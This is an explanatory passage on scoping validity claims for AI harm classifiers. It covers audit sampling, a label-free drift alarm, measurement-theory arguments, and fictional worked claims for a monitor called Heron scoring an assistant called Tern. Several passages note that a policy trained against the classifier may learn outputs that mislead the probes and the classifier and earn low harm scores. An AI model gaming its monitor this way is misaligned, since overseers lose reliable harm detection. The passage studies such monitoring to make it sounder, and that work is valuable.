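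Such audits can be practical because training prompts often produce more harm than real traffic does. In the earlier worked example of training against a classifier's score, precision fell from 83% to 45% and recall from 90% to 31%. Reading 50 flagged outputs before training and 50 after would reveal the fall in precision. Reading 1,000 unflagged outputs each time would find about 11 harmful ones. If we treat the number of correct flags as known, this count puts recall between 84% and 95% before training and between 20% and 48% afterwards. If only one output in a thousand were harmful, the same number of readings could not show such a change.

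Between audits, an automatic alarm can signal when another audit is needed. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built one that needs no labels while it runs. They trained two probes on a harm classifier's internal state, one to estimate the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong and the other to do the same for an "unsafe" verdict. The alarm goes off when the number of doubtful verdicts stays above its usual level. This can catch harm that the classifier passes as safe, which the flag rate would miss.

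After an alarm, a reviewer labels 300 recent items, and the system retrains the probes and tests them on another 300. If the result is not good enough, the system can request up to three more batches of 300 before it recommends retraining the classifier itself.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on Llama Guard 3 with a public dataset of prompts and responses. They left ten kinds of harm out of the probes' training data, then added them to the traffic one at a time, gradually raising each one's share from zero to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic. A simpler monitor that compares the distribution of the classifier's scores over time also detected every case, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms. The probes therefore gave slightly earlier warning but led to more unnecessary audits. Retraining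 the probes restored performance to within five percentage points of its earlier level in 79 of a separate set of 100 runs.

An alarm at 11.5% of traffic comes far too late for harm that normally makes up 0.1%, and a rise to 0.5% would probably go unnoticed. About 420 of the added items had already arrived by the median alarm. The experiments also simulated the changes by adding material from the same dataset, and they used a language model's judgements as ground truth. Nobody has tested the alarm on a policy in training, which may learn to produce outputs that mislead both the probes and the classifier.

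The alarm can also become less sensitive to harm as harmful material enters its baseline. In five longer tests, Sandoval and Topcu added one kind of harm after another and, after each successful repair, treated the new mixture as the baseline. Two of these tests ended with a new kind of harm that raised no alarm. Because only an alarm triggered an audit, the system collected no labels that could show whether the new material was doing damage. Audits on a fixed schedule would have collected them.

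## Why a validity claim for a harm classifier must name a distribution

An audit can support a statement such as "40% of this classifier's flags on last month's replies were correct". Developers usually want to make a broader claim, for example, that the classifier measures harm. That claim is incomplete unless it specifies which outputs the classifier is scoring, because the amount of error depends on those outputs.

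### The argument in steps

1. Harm is a concept, and a harm classifier stands in for it. People who rely on a flag treat it as a substitute for a careful judgement under some definition of harm.
2. The substitute can be overinclusive, flagging harmless outputs, or underinclusive, missing harmful ones. The size of the first fault is 1 − precision, and the size of the second is 1 − recall.
3. Both are averages over a distribution of outputs D:

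$$1-\text{precision} = P_D(\text{harmless} \mid \text{flagged}) \qquad 1-\text{recall} = P_D(\text{not flagged} \mid \text{harmful})$$

4. A classifier validly measures harm to the extent that both faults are small. "This classifier validly measures harm" is therefore incomplete until the speaker names D, just as "the coast is two hours away" is incomplete without a starting point.

An unqualified validity claim is false for any classifier that makes mistakes if it is read as a claim about every distribution. Suppose a classifier flags one harmful text and one harmless text, and misses another harmful text. In a collection with 99 copies of the flagged harmful text, 1,881 of the harmless text and one of the missed text, precision is 5% and recall is 99%. With one copy of the harmless text and 1,881 of the missed text instead, precision is 99% and recall is 5%. Other mixes of the three texts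 can give any other pair of values between 0 and 1.

Nobody's traffic looks like that, and most people who call a classifier valid without naming a distribution probably have an ordinary one in mind. But a benchmark and a month of traffic can both be called ordinary, and a classifier's precision can differ greatly between two such distributions. The self-harm detector described earlier had a precision of 98% on Reddit posts and 30% on chatbot logs.

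### Validity in measurement theory

Researchers who study psychological and educational tests reached a similar view long ago. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) writes that validity is a property of the meaning of a test's scores, not of the test itself. Scores depend on the questions, the people who take the test and the setting. Researchers therefore have to keep checking empirically whether scores have the same meaning in other populations or settings. Messick's definition of "score" includes ratings of objects, such as the quality of artistic products, so it also covers ratings of a model's outputs.

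Messick names two threats to validity. A test may leave out part of what it should measure (construct underrepresentation), or its scores may depend on something irrelevant (construct-irrelevant variance), as when a test of subject knowledge is so hard to read that it penalises poor readers. These resemble underinclusiveness and overinclusiveness, but they are causes of error, whereas precision and recall measure the resulting errors. One irrelevant influence can cause both false positives and false negatives. For example, a classifier that reacts to tone may flag a rude but harmless reply and pass a polite one that explains how to commit fraud.

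*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) treats the interpretation of a score as a chain of inferences, each with assumptions that need support. In Kane's example, an algebra test places students in either calculus or a remedial course, and the chain runs from the score to skill in algebra, then to readiness for calculus, and then to the choice of course. Even someone who says only that "John got a 60 on the placement test" leaves out the date, the room and the person who marked the test, on the assumption that none of them matters. "The classifier has an F1 of 0.9" omits the dataset, the threshold and the model that wrote the texts, all of which do matter.

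For a harm classifier, the chain has four links:

- From a flag to the verdict that a careful reader would give under the stated definition.
- From the outputs that people read to the distribution those outputs came from. Kane calls this generalization.
- From that distribution to other outputs, such as next month's. Kane calls this extrapolation.
- From the verdict to an action, such as blocking the reply.

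Kane advises putting the most effort into the most doubtful link and warns against choosing evidence because it is easy to collect. A benchmark score mainly supports the first two links, for the benchmark's own texts. For a harm classifier, the third link is usually the doubtful one, and another benchmark does little to strengthen it unless the benchmark's texts resemble the traffic.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to machine learning. They distinguish a construct, a concept that nobody can observe directly, from its operationalization, the procedure that produces a number for it. They describe seven aspects of construct validity, including whether the measure covers the whole concept, whether it agrees with other established measures, and what happens when people use it. They see validity as always a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*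 (2025) applies their framework to language models used as judges and likewise treats validity as dependent on context.

Two of the checks that Jacobs and Wallach discuss can mislead for a harm classifier. One is test-retest reliability, which means getting the same measurement again when nothing has changed. A frozen classifier that always gives the same text the same score is perfectly reliable, even while its recall on a changing policy collapses. The other is agreement with existing measures. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement gives false security if the existing measures are poorly validated, because the new measure may share their flaws. Two harm classifiers trained on similar data can agree closely and miss the same harm.

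Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to so broad a notion of validity, arguing that the word has covered two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it. The argument about distributions doesn't depend on this dispute because it concerns only the first, whether a flag means that an output is harmful. D enters the calculation before anyone decides what to do with the flag.

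### Recall and the false positive rate as fixed properties

Precision depends on the base rate, but recall and the false positive rate do not change when only the base rate shifts. A critic could therefore propose using those two measures instead, since they look like properties of the classifier itself.

Publishing the two rates and letting each operator supply a base rate works only without within-class shift, meaning that the distributions of harmful texts and of harmless texts each stay the same. The developer therefore still has to say which harmful and harmless texts the rates describe. When the self-harm detector moved from Reddit to chatbot logs, its recall fell from 96% to 36%.

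The two rates also do not show how likely a flagged output is to be harmful. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the US justice system to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues found that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly scored white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score carried the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Later papers proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive value when the groups reoffend at different rates.

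Precision depends on the base rate as well as on recall and the false positive rate. Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% in two groups. If half of the first group reoffends, 75% of its high-risk scores are correct. If 30% of the second group does, only 56% are. Jacobs and Wallach see the dispute as one about values, since the two sides had different ideas of fairness. A harm classifier with equal error rates on two products will likewise produce less trustworthy flags on the product where harmful outputs are rarer.

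### Whether the definition fits the concept

Some faults in a harm classifier can be found without sampling outputs or specifying their distribution. If the classifier's written rules leave out financial fraud, anyone who thinks fraud is harmful can see the gap by reading them. This is a problem of content validity, which is how fully an operationalization captures the concept.

That is correct, and it is a good reason to include the definition in any validity claim. Jacobs and Wallach note that some concepts have several conflicting interpretations, and they advise stating which one a measure is meant to capture. Harm is surely such a concept. Someone who rejects the stated definition disagrees about values, and labelling more outputs will not settle that disagreement.

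How well a definition fits does not limit the number of errors, however. Suppose a classifier has rules that omit fraud and applies them perfectly. Under a definition that includes fraud, its recall is one minus the share of harmful outputs whose only harm is fraud. Its recall could be 99% for a children's tutor and 40% for an assistant that drafts sales emails. A classifier with a perfect definition can also make many errors if it applies the definition badly.

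A healthcare example in Jacobs and Wallach's paper shows how a flawed definition can harm some groups more than others. To find the patients with the greatest care needs, many hospitals used models that predicted care costs. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs because their access to care differed. In the model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. Anyone could have noticed beforehand that cost differs from need, but how many patients the model overlooked depended on the population. Using cost in place of need might have done less damage where everyone had similar access to care.

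Curated datasets are useful for establishing content validity. Messick asks that the tasks in a test cover all the important parts of a domain, with importance judged by function. A test set with 50 requests for each kind of weapon can show whether a classifier recognises them all, which a random sample of traffic might never do. Such a set supports a claim about coverage, but the classifier's precision on it applies only to that mix of texts.

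### Costs instead of precision

An operator may not care about precision at all. As the rule for setting thresholds shows, a classifier whose flags are mostly false can be well worth using if a miss is bad enough. On this view, a validity claim should state whether using the classifier reduces the total loss from misses and false flags.

The difficulty is that total cost depends on the base rate too. If a false alarm costs $c_{FA}$ and a miss costs $c_M$, the average cost per output is

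$$\pi(1-R)\,c_M + (1-\pi)F\,c_{FA}$$

Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 50 units and a false alarm as a loss of one, and the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The table compares using this classifier on a million outputs with flagging none of them.

| Base rate | Cost with the classifier | Cost of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69,800 | 500,000 |
| 0.01% | 20,498 | 5,000 |

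The classifier removes most of the loss in the first case and quadruples it in the second. The two options have the same loss at a base rate of about 0.044%. The loss from a miss is also an average over the harmful outputs, so it changes if they shift from insults to instructions for making weapons.

The consequences of errors matter to the claim because they determine how much error is acceptable. Kane argues in a later paper, *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use based on it, and that rejecting a use does not necessarily undermine the interpretation. An operator could accept that 40% of a classifier's flags are correct and send all flagged replies to reviewers, but refuse to block replies on the same evidence.

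### A model that keeps changing

During training, a model's output distribution changes at every step, so a claim tied to one distribution may soon stop applying. Developers can deal with this by stating either a family of distributions that the claim covers or a point at which it expires.

One such family is all mixtures of known kinds of text. In an earlier example, a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary harmless texts and 10% of sensitive ones. As long as the rate for each kind stays the same, the overall false positive rate stays between those two values for any mix. At a base rate of 1% and a recall of 90%, precision is then between 8% and 65%. This range is wide, but it holds for every mixture of the two kinds. It does not cover kinds of text that nobody has tested.

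Another family consists of the distributions that stay close to the one already audited. Suppose that no harmless text becomes more than B times as common among harmless outputs as it was before. Each wrongly flagged text then contributes at most B times as much to the false positive rate, so

$$F_{\text{new}} \leq B \times F_{\text{old}}$$

The same reasoning applies to the share of harm the classifier misses, except that B now limits the change among harmful outputs. With B at 3, a false positive rate of 2% could rise to at most 6%, and missed harm could rise from 10% to at most 30% of all harm. In the earlier example with the same penalty for every flag, missed harm rose from 10% to 53% of all harm, so training had changed the harmful outputs by more than a B of 3 allows.

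B is hard to establish. A developer can calculate how probable any output is under the old policy and the new one, but small differences multiply over a long text. If the new policy gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% higher, the whole text becomes about 145 times as likely. A limit that holds for every text will therefore often be too large to be useful. Limits on broad kinds of text are easier to check, but they also require assuming that the error rate within each kind does not change.

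An expiry point needs no such assumption about the future, since the developer repeats the audit at set checkpoints. It takes more labelling, and the developer must still extrapolate between checkpoints. Repeating the audit fits Messick's view of validation as a continuing process. Kane notes that interpretations and uses can change over time, and that the evidence they need changes with them. Kane also points out that more ambitious claims are more useful but need more support. A developer faces this trade-off when choosing between a wide family of distributions and a short expiry date.

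### A claim for monitoring

Suppose a company uses a harm classifier called Heron to monitor replies from its assistant, Tern. Both are fictional. A properly scoped claim could read as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition of harm | A reply is harmful if it gives practical help with violence, weapons, fraud or self-harm, or if it threatens or demeans someone. Profanity, fiction and news reporting do not count by themselves. |
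| Outputs | All 2,000,000 English replies to consumer users from June 1 to June 30, 2026 |
| Versions | Tern 3.1 with its May 2026 instructions; Heron 2 |
| Threshold | 0.80, which flagged 6,000 replies |
| Base rate | 0.14% (0.12% to 0.24%) |
| Precision | 40% (37% to 43%) |
| Recall | 86% (50% to 91%) |
| Use | Sending flagged replies to human reviewers |
| Changes that void the claim | A new version of Tern or Heron, new instructions, a new threshold or definition, a new language or group of users, a weekly flag rate outside 0.2% to 0.4%, or a monthly check of 200 flags with fewer than 60 correct |
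| Expiry | December 31, 2026 |

The figures come from 9,000 labelled replies. Readers found 400 harmful replies among 1,000 flagged ones, 40 among 2,000 drawn from the 20,000 that scored between 0.30 and 0.80, and none among 6,000 drawn from the remaining 1,974,000. Scaled up to all replies, that gives about 2,400 correct flags and 400 misses. The interval for recall is so wide mainly because there could be up to roughly 1,600 more misses among the low-scoring replies, even though readers found none in the 6,000 they checked. The company should therefore not claim that Heron catches most of the harm, although the best estimate of recall is 86%.

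The claim supports using Heron to flag replies for review, where staff will see three false alarms for every two correct flags, but not to block replies, because 60% of those blocked would be harmless. The flag rate and the monthly check can reveal a rise in false alarms, but not a new kind of harm that Heron scores near zero. This is one reason the claim has an expiry date.

Each figure also needs enough context for readers to interpret it. Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, recommend recording the sample size, denominator, model, configuration and time with every evaluation score. They add that a result under test conditions does not establish reliability in production.

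The company should also state that it did not use the audited replies to train Heron or choose its threshold. The report on the Polish classifier Baszta shows why. Górski and colleagues excluded one public benchmark because they found that 899 of its 900 items had entered their training data. They had also chosen their best model by its results on Gadzi Język, and they warn that this biases its scores there. Baszta's lead over Bielik Guard on F1 averaged over the categories disappeared once both classifiers had thresholds tuned on the same data.

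### A claim for use as a training reward

The monitoring claim covers only replies that Tern wrote without any pressure to score well, so it does not justify training Tern against Heron. Jacobs and Wallach describe the effects of such pressure in American schools. Districts judged teachers by changes in their students' test scores, which led schools to manipulate their scores and encouraged teachers to teach to the test. Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its score, so a claim about a reward has to cover the outputs that this pressure produces.

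A second version for this use could read:

> Heron 2's score is an acceptable penalty for harmful replies in one training run of Tern, up to step 250. The definition of harm is the same as for monitoring. The run uses 20,000 fixed prompts, 30% of them harmful requests. The reward is a helpfulness score minus Heron's score, with a KL penalty of 0.05. Readers audited one reply to every prompt at steps 0, 100 and 200. The claim lapses if the prompts, the reward or the KL penalty changes, if missed harm exceeds 1% of replies in any audit, or if Tern refuses more than 6% of harmless prompts.

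At each checkpoint, readers labelled every flagged reply and 4,000 random unflagged ones. The results, again fictional, come with 95% intervals.

| | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged replies | 1,000 | 400 | 240 |
| Precision | 85% (83–87%) | 70% (65–74%) | 55% (49–61%) |
| Recall | 85% (80–89%) | 70% (62–79%) | 55% (45–66%) |
| Missed harm, share of all replies | 0.76% (0.5–1.1%) | 0.59% (0.4–0.9%) | 0.54% (0.3–0.8%) |
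| Harmless prompts refused | 3% | 4% | 5% |

This version adds a series of measurements because a single pair of precision and recall figures would be out of date within a few dozen steps. It includes the amount of missed harm as well as recall, since recall can fall while missed harm becomes rarer. Here the intervals overlap too much to show whether missed harm fell or stayed the same. It also includes the refusal rate, because training can remove harmless replies without this showing up in Heron's own statistics.

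The company also has to limit how far past the last audit its claim extends. Steps 201 to 250 come after that audit, so the company is assuming that 50 more steps will not change Tern's replies much more than the previous 100 did. Precision fell by 15 points in each of the first two hundred-step periods, so extending the claim by 50 steps is defensible, but extending it by 500 would be reckless.

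The table also doesn't show how well Heron distinguishes harmful from harmless replies to the same prompt. Precision and recall pool replies to all prompts, but the training algorithm learns only from differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. A classifier that gave 0.9 to every reply to a harmful request and 0.1 to everything else could have a high ROC-AUC on the pooled replies, because most harmful replies follow harmful requests. But Tern would learn nothing from it, because all replies to the same prompt would get the same score. The company should therefore report, at each checkpoint, how often Heron scores the harmful reply higher than the harmless one on prompts that drew both.

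If the company later releases the trained model, it will also need a new monitoring claim. The June figures describe replies from Tern 3.1, and the new model has learned to get low scores from Heron.
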